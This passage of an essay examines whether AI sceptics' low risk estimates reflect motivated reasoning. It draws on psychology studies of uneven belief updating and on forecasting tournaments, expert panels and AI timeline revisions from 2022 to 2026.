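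In the 2022 exchange on Aaronson's blog about GPT-3's mistakes, Pinker added that even if larger models stopped making them, that wouldn't show AGI was near. He also argued that experiments and clinical trials would limit how fast even a brilliant machine could advance science. He had therefore published his other reasons before the models improved. In a passage reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker says that his argument "extends to more powerful systems", but we would need to know when he first wrote it to tell whether it also came before the improvements.

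These texts show that Pinker didn't invent new reasons after the old one failed, but they don't explain why his conclusion hasn't changed. A risk estimate depends on both the capability forecast and the risk if that capability is reached, so Pinker's estimate should rise as his doubts about capability weaken, even if his other reasons keep it very low.

In September, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". That word doesn't show whether he has changed his estimate, because a person could use it for a scenario they gave a 0.001% chance and still use it after raising that to 0.01%.

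Dates can't rule out a motive here either. In another essay adapted from the 2018 book, Pinker wrote that "moaning that we're doomed" would not make the world safer. Someone who thinks talk of doom does harm has a reason to want the risk to be low. The book contains both this view and the doubts about capability, so its publication date can't show which came first.

### Remembered beliefs

Texts written at the time matter because people remember their old beliefs badly. Before President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes, and afterwards asked them to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. A sceptic who accepts AI's progress today may likewise sincerely but wrongly remember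 expecting it and always basing their case on slow adoption.

People also misremember their old opinions as closer to their new ones. In a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, school students gave their views on busing children to integrate schools racially. Some later took part in a discussion that changed their minds. When the researchers asked what they had originally thought, these students gave answers much closer to their new views.

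Memory can also exaggerate a change. Michael Conway and Michael Ross (1984) studied students who took a study-skills course that barely improved their grades. Afterwards the students remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, so they believed they had improved. A writer describing a change of mind could make the same mistake. Bregman remembers laughing in 2024 when ChatGPT couldn't count the letter r in "strawberry". He may well have laughed, but a column or message from that year would be better evidence of how firmly he dismissed AI.

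Joan's memory is no more reliable. If she says she doubted AGI long before her grandson's question, she may be right, or she may be projecting her present view onto her years with the vendors. A letter from 1998 complaining about the vendors' software would help show when the doubt began.

### Asking the same people again

A panel survey avoids the problem by asking the same people the same questions repeatedly. Public figures sometimes leave a record of only one of the two beliefs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an essay in June 2025 on why he didn't think AGI was right around the corner. By November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). To see whether Patel's worry followed his forecast, a researcher would also need his risk estimates from both dates.

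With both answers from many people, a researcher can fit a cross-lagged model, which uses each belief in one year to predict the other belief in the next:

later forecast = a × earlier forecast + b × earlier risk estimate

later risk estimate = p × earlier risk estimate + q × earlier forecast

If q is positive, then among people who start with the same risk estimate, those with higher capability forecasts tend to give higher risk estimates later, as we would expect if risk beliefs follow capability beliefs. If b is positive, people with low risk estimates tend to lower their capability forecasts later, as we would expect from motivated dismissal.

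Ellen Hamaker, Rebecca Kuiper and Raoul Grasman (2015) pointed out in *A Critique of the Cross-Lagged Panel Model* that this method confuses lasting differences between people with changes in each person's mind. Suppose neither belief affects the other. Everyone has a fixed outlook on AI, and each answer is that outlook plus a random error that varies as much as people's outlooks do. If both questions use the same scale, a, b, p and q will all be one-third. Joan's forecast in a single year is an unreliable guide to her outlook, so her risk estimate that year helps to predict her next forecast. In the model, this looks as though her risk estimate influenced her forecast.

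Hamaker and colleagues solve this by giving each person their own average. The researcher then checks whether a year when Joan's risk estimate is unusually low *for her* tends to come before a year when her forecast is too. In the example with random wobbles, it doesn't, and the apparent influence disappears. This version needs at least three rounds of questions.

An annual survey would still miss the order of changes that happen quickly. If Joan reads about a new model and raises both her forecast and her risk estimate that afternoon, the survey will show the two numbers changing together. Researchers would learn more by asking shortly before and after major announcements. They should also ask for estimates of conditional risk, to see whether forecasts fall when those estimates rise.

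An experiment could control the order by randomly assigning half the participants to give their capability forecast first and the other half to give their risk estimate first. If people are reporting settled beliefs, the two groups should give similar forecasts. If thinking about catastrophe makes people want AGI to be far away, those who see the risk question first should give lower capability forecasts. A general attitude could instead raise their forecasts, because a question about extinction might make AI seem more formidable.

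The experiment would be most useful with people who have never thought about either question, because the researcher would largely decide which belief they form first. With someone like Joan, it would change only what she is thinking about when she answers.

Lower forecasts after the risk question wouldn't be enough to prove a motive, because people who have just written "1%" for extinction might give a small number for AGI out of habit. A third group should therefore begin with a question about something equally unlikely but harmless. If forecasts typically vary by about 30 percentage points, the study would need nearly 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 5 points.

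## Uneven updating and how it is measured

Even if nobody can establish which belief Joan formed first, a researcher can observe how she responds to new information about AI. If she wants AGI to be far away, we would expect her to update unevenly. To check, the researcher needs a scale on which equally strong evidence produces steps of equal size.

Percentages don't work that way. The twofold evidence that takes an honest Joan from 10% up to 18% takes her only down to 5% when it points the other way, although she has treated both alike. The steps become equal if we use the logarithm of her odds:

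log of new odds = log of old odds + log of likelihood ratio

Joan's 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and the natural logarithm of those odds is −2.20. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69 and the logarithm of one-half is −0.69, so the two pieces of news move her log odds by 0.69 in opposite directions. They would move the log odds of her neighbour, who starts at 90%, by the same amounts.

Suppose Joan hears both. If she weighs them equally, her estimate rises to −1.50, or 18%, and then returns to exactly 10%. If she instead gives welcome news its full weight and unwelcome news only half, her estimate rises by 0.35, falls by 0.69, and ends at −2.54, or about 7%. After ten such pairs, it would be 0.35%, although the evidence as a whole favoured neither side.

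People can also be slow to change their minds without being uneven, which psychologists call conservatism. If Joan gave all news half its weight, she would still return to 10% after each pair. And someone who starts at 0.1% and hears the unwelcome news should go only to 0.2%, a change so small that a critic could easily mistake it for a refusal to listen.

### News about oneself

Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, measured the two weights directly. In their main analysis, 656 students took an IQ test and stated the probability that they had scored in the top half. Each student then received four signals, one at a time, each either "top" or "bottom" and correct 75% of the time. A "top" signal is three times as likely for someone in the top half as for someone in the bottom half, so Bayes' rule determines how much it should raise any student's estimate. Students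 had a better chance of winning money if they reported their beliefs honestly.

On a scale where 1 is the correct weight, the students gave good news a weight of 0.37 and bad news 0.30, so they updated far too little on both, and slightly less on bad news. For the 224 students who received two signals of each kind, the signals cancelled out and their confidence should not have changed, but it rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points. Students who did well on the test were just as uneven as those who did badly, which counts against the idea that they couldn't do the reasoning.

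A month later, some of the students repeated the task with signals about a robot's ability instead of their own. Mobius and colleagues report that both biases were weaker, and take this as evidence that the students had been protecting their self-image. This evidence is good for conservatism, because the same students gave news about the robot roughly twice as much weight as news about themselves, but it is poor for unevenness. Among the 39 students in the main comparison, the weights for good and bad news were 0.43 and 0.33 for their own ability, and 0.79 and 0.69 for the robot's. The gap between good and bad news was about 0.10 in both cases, and either gap could have been due to chance.

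Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, found a clearer contrast when they gave people news about their intelligence and beauty. People followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news, but after bad news they gave too little weight to the signal's strength, and their answers became much less predictable. In a neutral task, the direction of the news made no difference.

*Good news and bad news are still news* (Coutts, 2018) found the opposite bias, even when people had no reason to care about the answer. Coutts asked 326 people about four events: two rolls of dice, correctly estimating the temperature in New York on a past day, and scoring in the top 15% on a quiz. The signals they received were right two-thirds of the time. For each event, people had an even chance of drawing a token that would let them win $80 if the event had happened.

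When people had a stake in an event, they gave a weight of 0.59 to signals that it had happened and 0.78 to signals that it hadn't. When they had no stake, the weights were 0.58 and 0.81. So they underweighted signals that the event had happened about equally, whether or not those signals were good news.

Coutts also shows how a badly chosen comparison can mislead. People gave bad news about their own quiz score 0.24 more weight than good news, but showed almost no gap when judging a stranger's score. The gap was even larger for the dice, at 0.35 and 0.48, although self-image was not at stake there. Without the dice results, a researcher might have concluded that people are gloomy about their own ability.

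Part of the explanation may be that people discount whichever signal they see less often. In the final round, people who received one "yes" and two "no" signals gave "yes" a weight of 0.31 and "no" a weight of 0.97. Those who received two "yes" signals and one "no" gave "yes" more weight than "no". Joan has heard forty years of failed promises and perhaps one success. If she gives the success too little weight, she may be making the same mistake as the people with the dice rather than thinking wishfully.

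### News about misfortunes

*How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (Sharot, Korn and Dolan, 2011) is closer to Joan's case because it tested beliefs about bad things that might happen in the future. Nineteen people estimated their chances of suffering 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, they saw the average risk for people like them, and later they estimated their own risk again. They changed their estimates by about 0.72 points for each extra point of difference when the average was lower than their first estimate, but by only 0.33 points when it was higher. They remembered the good and bad figures equally well, so selective memory doesn't explain the gap.

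Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* that this pattern is a statistical artefact. They compared people's answers with what Bayes' rule requires, found no optimistic updating in five experiments, and concluded that there was not yet a robust test for it.

One difficulty is that how someone should respond to an average risk depends on what they thought the average was and how they think their own risk differs from it. Suppose a woman thinks the average risk of a disease is 40%, but puts her own at 20% because nobody in her family has had it. She then learns that the average is 30%, which is good news. If her family history counts for as much as before, her own estimate should fall to about 14%. But the original task compares the 30% with her 20% and classifies it as bad news, so when she lowers her estimate, she seems to be ignoring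 a warning. The opposite error occurs with people who think their risk is above average, but most people expect fewer misfortunes than the average person.

The dispute continued over pleasant events, such as winning a prize. Optimists should respond more when they learn that such an event is more likely than they thought. Marks and Baines (2017) recount in *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events* that Shah's participants responded more when they learned it was less likely, which suggested that the task was biased, not the people. But Marks and Baines point out that the bad news about pleasant events in those experiments was also more surprising. It differed from people's estimates by 13.6 points on average, compared with 7.3 for good news, and people change their estimates more after bigger surprises. *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, a reply from Sharot's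 side, reports optimistic updating for both pleasant and unpleasant events once the design avoids such problems.

The results since then have been mixed. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, reported uneven updating even for neutral events, where wishful thinking could not explain it. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, found no uneven updating among 100 people who considered events such as buying laundry detergent. They also listed four other analyses of Burton's data, only one of which showed a clear bias in the combined results. In *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, healthy people changed their estimates by 12.5 points after good news about misfortunes and 8.0 after bad news, but by 7.8 points after either kind of news about pleasant events. Perhaps people are more strongly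 motivated to deny threats than to expect pleasant events. But a flaw in the task could also produce this pattern, so these experiments only weakly support the claim that people discount bad news about AI.

### When distrust looks like bias

Most news about AI reaches Joan as somebody's claim, so she also has to decide whether to believe it. *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) examined this kind of decision with 48 students who supported or opposed capital punishment. The students read about two supposed studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing and reported holding their original views more strongly afterwards. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) later showed that people spend longer on arguments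 that contradict their beliefs and try harder to refute them.

It is less clear that people's views move apart. The students in Lord's study reported how their own opinions had changed, and such reports may be inaccurate. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and again found that people judged essays by whether they agreed with them. The studies also found polarisation in people's reported attitude change on capital punishment, generally stronger among those with extreme views. In 1996, *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* concluded that people with moderate views rarely become more extreme after reading mixed evidence.

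People who respond unevenly may still be reasoning correctly. Suppose an AI company is about to report on its attempt to run a building site. An honest company would have an 80% chance of reporting success if AGI is coming this century and a 20% chance if it isn't. Joan thinks there is a 10% chance that the company is honest and a 90% chance that it would announce success whatever happened. For her, the probability of a success report is 98% if AGI is coming (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 100%) and 92% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is only 1.07, so a success report should raise her forecast of AGI this century from 10% to 10.6%.

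If the company admits failure, Joan can conclude that it is honest, because a dishonest company would never admit it. Failure is four times as likely if AGI isn't coming, so her forecast should fall to 2.7%. She has followed Bayes' rule for both reports, yet her forecast barely changes after the unwelcome one and changes a lot after the welcome one, as a motivated person's would. A neighbour who trusts the company completely should change their forecast by the same amount in log-odds after either report.

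Honest people can even move in opposite directions on the same evidence. If Joan thought companies mostly boast about demonstrations when their research has stalled, a boast would lower her forecast. In *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014), the psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed that different starting probabilities for the claim aren't enough to cause this. If Joan and her neighbour agree about how likely the boast is if the claim is true, and how likely it is if the claim is false, they must move in the same direction. They can diverge only if they disagree about something else, such as why companies boast.

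In 2019, James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised the same problem for research on climate change. A person who rejects a climate scientist's report may be protecting a political identity, or may want an accurate answer but distrust the scientist. Most study designs can't separate these explanations. Measuring trust helps only if researchers measure it before people hear the news. If Joan's reasoning is motivated, she might decide that the company is dishonest *because* it reported success. A researcher who then adjusted for her distrust would remove the bias along with the confounding factor.

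### Using trust to detect a motive

In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), the economist Michael Thaler tested people's trust in a source of information. He asked Americans factual questions on political subjects such as crime and refugees. Each person gave a figure that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the answer was higher or lower than their figure, from a source that either always told the truth or always lied, and judged which kind of source it was.

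Each person thought "higher" and "lower" equally likely, so a truthful source and a lying one were equally likely to send either message. Neither message should therefore have changed how much the person trusted the source. People nevertheless trusted messages more when the message favoured their political party. A strong prior can't explain this, because the test starts from each person's existing belief, however biased.

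Thaler also tried the method with news that was merely pleasant, such as news about cancer survival, and found no sign that people trusted it more than unpleasant news. If the same is true of AI, the fact that a future without catastrophe is nicer to think about may bias people little. Loyalty to a side in the argument or a threatened self-image would be a more likely source of bias.

The test would be easy to adapt to AI. Joan could estimate what share of tasks an AI system completed on a recent benchmark, picking a figure she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. If she gives 40%, and is more inclined to think the source is lying when the message is "higher" than when it is "lower", her prior doubts about AI aren't the reason, because her estimate already reflects them. Someone who works on AI safety may show the opposite bias.

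Calling sceptics closed-minded would also require evidence that they update less than other people. Political psychologists have argued for decades about a similar accusation against conservatives. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right...*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought together researchers who disagreed about it to design a test they all considered fair. They listed 44 measures of rigidity but agreed on only one, which was how far people change their beliefs in response to evidence.

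The researchers first surveyed about 2,000 people to find matched political claims, and sources that the left and the right trusted about equally. One pair of claims was that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. Participants rated a claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, read evidence for it, and rated it again. Across two studies with 6,181 people, most participants moved towards the evidence. In one study, liberals moved 20.4 points and conservatives 17.7. In the other, liberals moved 14.7 points and conservatives 12.8. People with more extreme politics moved slightly less than moderates.

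Bowes and colleagues call these differences very small and doubt that they matter in practice. The ratings also had a ceiling, so people who already agreed with a claim had less room to move. The main comparison was between groups, which doesn't show whether each person responded more to welcome evidence. But once the researchers balanced the claims and the sources, a supposedly large difference in open-mindedness nearly disappeared. A similar test might also find that AI sceptics are little more rigid than other people.

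### How experts defend failed forecasts

Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist who worked on that collaboration, had earlier found uneven updating among experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking specialists to make a forecast and to say how confident they were in their general view of a country, how likely the predicted outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. These answers determine how much the outcome should change an expert's confidence in that view. Experts whose forecasts succeeded raised their confidence about as much as their answers required, but those whose forecasts failed lowered it by much less than they should have.

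The experts defended their wrong forecasts in several ways. Some who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power said they were almost right, because the hardliners' coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded. Others said only their timing was off, and that a country such as Canada would still break up eventually. Some blamed a shock that nobody could have foreseen, and others said they had made the right mistake, because underestimating the Soviet threat would have been worse.

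Any of these defences may be true. But an expert who says she was "just off on timing" is changing how much the evidence counts after seeing it. Suppose she is 50% confident in her view, and says a country has an 80% chance of breaking up within ten years if she is right and a 20% chance if her rival is. If the country stays together, the likelihood ratio is 20% divided by 80%, or one-quarter, and her confidence should fall to 20%. If she now says her view never implied a date, she is withdrawing the 80% estimate, and would have to admit that a break-up within ten years would also have been weaker support for her view. Tetlock found that experts who had been right seldom volunteered that they had almost been wrong.

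Both sides of the AI debate can use these defences. Someone who expected AGI by 2025 can say they were only wrong about the timing, and a sceptic can say they were almost right because the machine needed some help. Neither defence proves motivated reasoning, since people also defend theories they have good reason to believe. But experts who defend failed forecasts far more readily than they question successful ones are updating unevenly, whatever the cause.

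### What a fair test on AI would need

A researcher should settle how strong the evidence would be before anyone knows the result, as Tetlock did. Suppose Joan says that an AI system running a building site for a year would be four times as likely if AGI is coming this century as if it isn't, and that the failure of a well-funded attempt would be four times as likely if AGI isn't coming. If she starts with a 10% chance of AGI this century, success should raise her estimate to 31% and failure should lower it to 2.7%.

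Suppose her forecast is 10% on two separate occasions, and she actually raises it to 18% after a success on one and lowers it to 2.7% after a collapse on the other. On the log-odds scale, she gave the unwelcome success half its weight and the welcome collapse its full weight, although she looks even-handed in percentages because she moved about eight points up and seven points down. The researcher could detect this only by asking for her forecast each time, and would again have to leave out anyone who answered 0%.

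Participants should also rate their trust in a source before they see its report, and the same source should deliver both welcome and unwelcome news. Each person needs roughly equal amounts of the two in random order, since Coutts's participants discounted the rarer kind. The researcher also has to choose what people read, because someone who avoids reading about AI can stay calm without misjudging any evidence. About 9% of the students in Mobius's experiment would have paid to avoid learning whether they were in the top half.

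The same people should do the same task, with the same starting probabilities, on a subject they don't care about. If they discount reports of success just as much there, the bias probably has nothing to do with AI. Another group should forecast twice with no news in between, because estimates can drift without it. *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* describes an experiment of this kind, in which 15 people estimated their risk of misfortunes without seeing the averages.

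The test would also need to be large. Mobius and colleagues analysed 2,448 revisions from 612 people and found a gap of 0.07 between the weights for good and bad news. If the bias among AI sceptics is that small, a well-run experiment could find it in the group, but nobody could detect it from the few times Joan has changed her mind.

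## How forecasters moved as AI advanced

Researchers on several projects recorded what people expected from AI before its recent advances, and a few of these researchers later questioned the same people again. Their records show who expected too little from AI and how much some of those people changed their views, though the researchers weren't looking for wishful thinking.

### The 2022 tournament

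From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics or nuclear war. They forecast and debated in four stages. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a reason to listen to each other.

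In this tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The debate moved neither group much, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a wider gap among 22 people chosen for a later project because they disagreed. One side started at 20% for existential catastrophe and the other at 0.12%.

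Both the experts and the superforecasters in the tournament refused to change their views, so if that were a sign of motivated reasoning, it would apply to both groups. The two groups may also have trusted different people before the tournament began. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

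Participants agreed much more about what AI would do in the next few years than about its risks, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, so near-term capability doesn't seem to have been the main thing dividing them. The AI experts did expect some capabilities a little sooner and thought very rapid economic growth more likely.

The groups differed more about AGI. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. The extinction question ran until 2100, so this ninefold gap can't be used to explain the eightfold gap over extinction. If the experts gave AGI an 80% chance by 2100, the superforecasters would have to give it only 10% for capability to explain the whole difference. The superforecasters on the institute's 2026 panel gave it 80%. Unless superforecasters have changed their minds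 enormously since 2022, most of the gap over extinction must come from different estimates of the risk if AGI is built.

### Who underestimated AI

By the middle of 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had become clear, and the institute scored them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI then achieved:

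| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results aren't independent, because rapid improvement in language models contributed to all of them. If they were, multiplying the four ratios would give about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI.

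The AI experts gave the Olympiad result only an 8.6% chance, even though their estimate of extinction risk was eight times the superforecasters'. A wish for a low risk estimate can't explain the experts' mistake, and whatever led them to expect too little from AI could have had the same effect on the superforecasters. The shared mistake is therefore poor evidence that the superforecasters' reasoning was motivated.

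The tournament's climate questions help interpret the difference between the groups, because faster progress on clean technology would be good news. Both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

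Superforecasters and experts both erred in a comforting direction, expecting clean technology too early and powerful AI too late. But if superforecasters had wanted comfort more than the experts did, they should have been more hopeful about hydrogen, and they were less so. A simpler explanation is that superforecasters expect most things to change slowly. Two climate questions are not much evidence, though, and climate specialists may have been too enthusiastic about their own field.

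Expecting little change is usually a good policy. Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than simple rules predicting that nothing would change or that recent trends would continue. A forecaster who had learned over the years that dramatic things seldom happen would have an honest reason to doubt that AI would win an Olympiad gold, much as Joan learned to doubt the vendors.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of various long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. So a good record on short-term questions gives little reason to trust someone's estimate of extinction risk, whether it is high or low.

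This doesn't test for motivated dismissal, because most of the questions had nothing to do with AI. A better test would use only the AI questions and check whether the people with the lowest estimates of AI risk had underestimated progress the most. A clear link would fit either explanation, but if there were no link, it would be hard to argue that doubts about near-term progress kept estimates of risk low.

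More recent forecasts show the same mistake. In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, while experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred. When Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, readers accused him of believing company hype. His own figures for the end of 2026 also turned out too low.

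The main exception was the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading their six-month predictions as six to eighteen months would have worked quite well. These leaders have an obvious commercial motive to predict fast progress, but they predicted more accurately than the superforecasters, who have much less at stake.

### Asking the same panel twice

Since 2025 the institute has run a panel that is better suited to measuring changes of mind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its monthly surveys of 339 experts. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions, and the institute plans to continue for three years. The paper's co-authors include Tetlock, who studied how experts defend failed forecasts, and Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly.

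In the summer of 2025, the panel forecast how much AI would matter by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Nine months later, in April and May 2026, the institute asked again. Among people who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found these average expected levels:

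| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. In 2025 the most common view among superforecasters was that AI would be the technology of the decade, and by 2026 it was that AI would be the technology of the century. If superforecasters had kept a low opinion of AI because it was comforting, we would expect them to have moved less than the experts.

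The shift is weaker evidence about motives than it looks. About 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to benefit the United States over the next 20 years, so many of them may have welcomed signs that its impact would be larger. Much of the individual movement may also have been noise, since 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level but 11% lowered theirs by as much, during nine months in which AI improved quickly.

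The panel's short-range forecasts also went out of date quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the spring survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

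To test whether people's estimates of AI risk follow their estimates of its capability, the Forecasting Research Institute would need to ask the same people about both, twice. The question it repeated measured neither directly. In May and June 2026, the institute did ask about catastrophe, defined as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, but its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports no earlier answers to compare. The panel's answers therefore show that expectations of AI rose, but not whether the same people became more worried.

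Those answers do suggest how large a change to look for. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2050. The figure was 1% if AI progressed slowly and remained only a capable assistant, and 5% if by 2030 it could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the experts' 2% estimate for 2050 would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress, because 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. The estimates for 2030 are 0.08% under slow progress, 1% under rapid progress and 0.3% overall, which imply a 24% chance. The two results may agree partly by luck, since group medians needn't combine like one person's probabilities and progress could fall somewhere between slow and rapid. Still, an expert with these views who doubled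 the chance of rapid progress to 50% should raise the 2050 estimate only from 2% to 3%, and many people would not bother to correct an answer by one percentage point.

The change would be even harder to see in someone who thinks AGI would be safe. A superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.5% if AGI is built, and raises the chance of AGI by 2100 from 80% to 95%, should raise their overall risk estimate from 0.40% to 0.48%. If they rounded to the nearest 0.5%, they would answer "0.5%" both times, and a critic might wrongly say they had ignored the progress in between.

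Forecasters may also have good reasons to change their estimates of conditional risk. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because society has less time to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before AI killed a tenth of humanity. Someone convinced by that argument could honestly lower their estimate of the risk from AGI after AI caused its first serious accident, because they would now expect governments to act.

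### Timelines that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates more often and more publicly than most forecasters. Its members worry about AI, so a critic might suspect them of finding reasons to bring AGI closer. Their record includes movement in both directions:

| Date of revision | Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself | 2027 | 2028 |
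| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | The group's forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher" | Even odds before 2029 for Kokotajlo, later for the others | Likely in 2027 for all the authors |

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) first revised their forecasts while they were still writing *AI 2027*, their best-known scenario, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains. They kept the story in 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year, although their median forecasts were later.

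Kokotajlo's dates then slipped further, to a median of late 2029 for an automated coder, which is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. The group expects the automated coder to come before an intelligence explosion, so the expected date of the explosion had moved back by at least a year or so since April 2025. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the speed in their scenario. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

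Others had doubts in the same period. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated the current trend to estimate that AI was four years away from completing month-long tasks 80% of the time. Its author didn't expect automation to start speeding up AI research substantially until then.

The forecast dates began to move earlier again in spring 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave several reasons, including faster growth in METR's measurements. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That may have been sensible, but a wish could influence this kind of judgment. A sceptic makes the opposite adjustment when he watches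 a machine run a building site and decides that the job was never very hard.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported dates only slightly earlier than before. The large change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

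All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. A superhuman AI researcher is one that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI.

These forecasters feared AI and still underestimated it, which is another reason not to treat underestimation as a sign of complacency. Mowshowitz, who also worries about AI, thinks many of the November revisions were overdue, since the companies had already been describing their rapid progress. But he also suspects that some people overreacted, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

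In 2025, worried forecasters moved their predicted dates later, which counts against the charge that worried people can only become more worried. It doesn't prove that they give equal weight to evidence in both directions. Judging that would require knowing how strong the disappointing evidence of 2025 and the impressive evidence of 2026 were.

It is also hard to tell how much their risk estimates changed. Lifland and colleagues warn that using a misaligned AI researcher to build better AI would put humanity in an extremely bad position, but that describes the risk only if someone does so, and they might have agreed with it a year earlier. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who responded to the forecast by giving "maybe 20%" to the possibility that misaligned AI would make normal life impossible for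 his readers within a year. His figure covers wars and released bioweapons as well as death and enslavement, and he didn't give an earlier estimate to compare it with.

How much a risk estimate should rise after a revision like November's depends on the period the estimate covers. Suppose a forecaster raises the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 from 20% to 60%, and puts the risk of catastrophe soon after its arrival at 30%. The risk from an arrival by the end of 2027 triples, from 6% to 18%. If the forecaster was already 95% sure that such AI would arrive by 2100 and is now 97% sure, the estimate for the century rises only from 28.5% to 29.1%. The century estimate should rise further if the forecaster thinks an early arrival leaves too little time for safety research. A forecaster who brings AGI forward by several years and barely changes their long-run risk estimate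 may therefore be coherent.

### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

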